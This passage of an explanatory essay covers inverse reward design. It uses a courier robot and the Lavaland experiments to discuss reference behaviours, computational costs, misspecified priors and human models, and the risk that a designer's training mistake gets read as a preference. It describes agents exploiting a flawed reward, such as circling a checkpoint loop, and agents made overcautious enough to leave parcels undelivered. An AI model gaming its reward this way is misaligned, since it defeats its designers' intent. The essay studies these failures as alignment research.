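The robot leaves its reference route only if another route scores higher on both rewards. No route beats the pavement on both, so a robot whose reference is the pavement stays on it. The loop scores higher than the lawn on both, so a robot whose reference is the lawn switches to circling. A robot whose reference is the pond drives into it.

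In Lavaland, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references: the robot's starting position, its average behaviour in training, and a measure of how much reward the environment offers overall. Average training behaviour worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. This reference would also work for the courier that trained in the small park, where it always took the pavement. With the starting position as the reference, a robot tends to stay put when it is very uncertain. For the courier, that is safer than entering the pond, but the parcels would not be delivered.

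### Costs and assumptions

These methods need far more computation than adding two rewards. Inverse reward design solves a planning problem for each reward it considers, and MIRD runs inverse reinforcement learning for every reward it samples. MIRD-IF may also have to consider $2^n$ mixed-weight rewards for $n$ features, which is over a million for 20 features. Mindermann and colleagues reduced the computation by computing behaviour in advance for a small pool of candidate rewards, but they too used simple environments. MIRD as tested also requires a known model of the environment and a list of all its states.

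The prior has to include something close to the true objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if Lavaland described terrain only by its colour values, probably no linear reward would match what people want, and more evidence would not help. The assumed link between objectives and behaviour can also be wrong. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) reports that inference tolerates moderate errors in the exponential choice model used here, but is much less tolerant if it assumes that people act perfectly. None of the standard models studied in the paper tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how actions change the world. Jeon and colleagues warn that an agent with a wrong model of people might infer a worse reward than a designer could write by hand.

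Even when the inference is right, caution can make a robot miss good outcomes. A robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain because it might be lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions, but a robot that stops to ask about every new path would be slow, and some decisions can't wait.

All versions of inverse reward design also assume that the designed reward was nearly right in training. This is plausible when designers adjust a reward until the agent behaves well, but it fails if nobody noticed a flaw that was already present. Suppose the courier's designer had trained the robot in the full park, where it circled the checkpoint, and could have written any of four rewards, one leading to each route. With $\beta = 0.1$, the likelihood of the chosen reward is 0.18 under the true objective, but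 0.42 under a false objective that differs only in valuing the loop at 12. Inverse reward design would therefore treat the designer's mistake as evidence that people like circling. Comparisons of the pavement with the loop can correct this, but comparisons of the pavement with the lawn cannot, because the two objectives agree on those routes.
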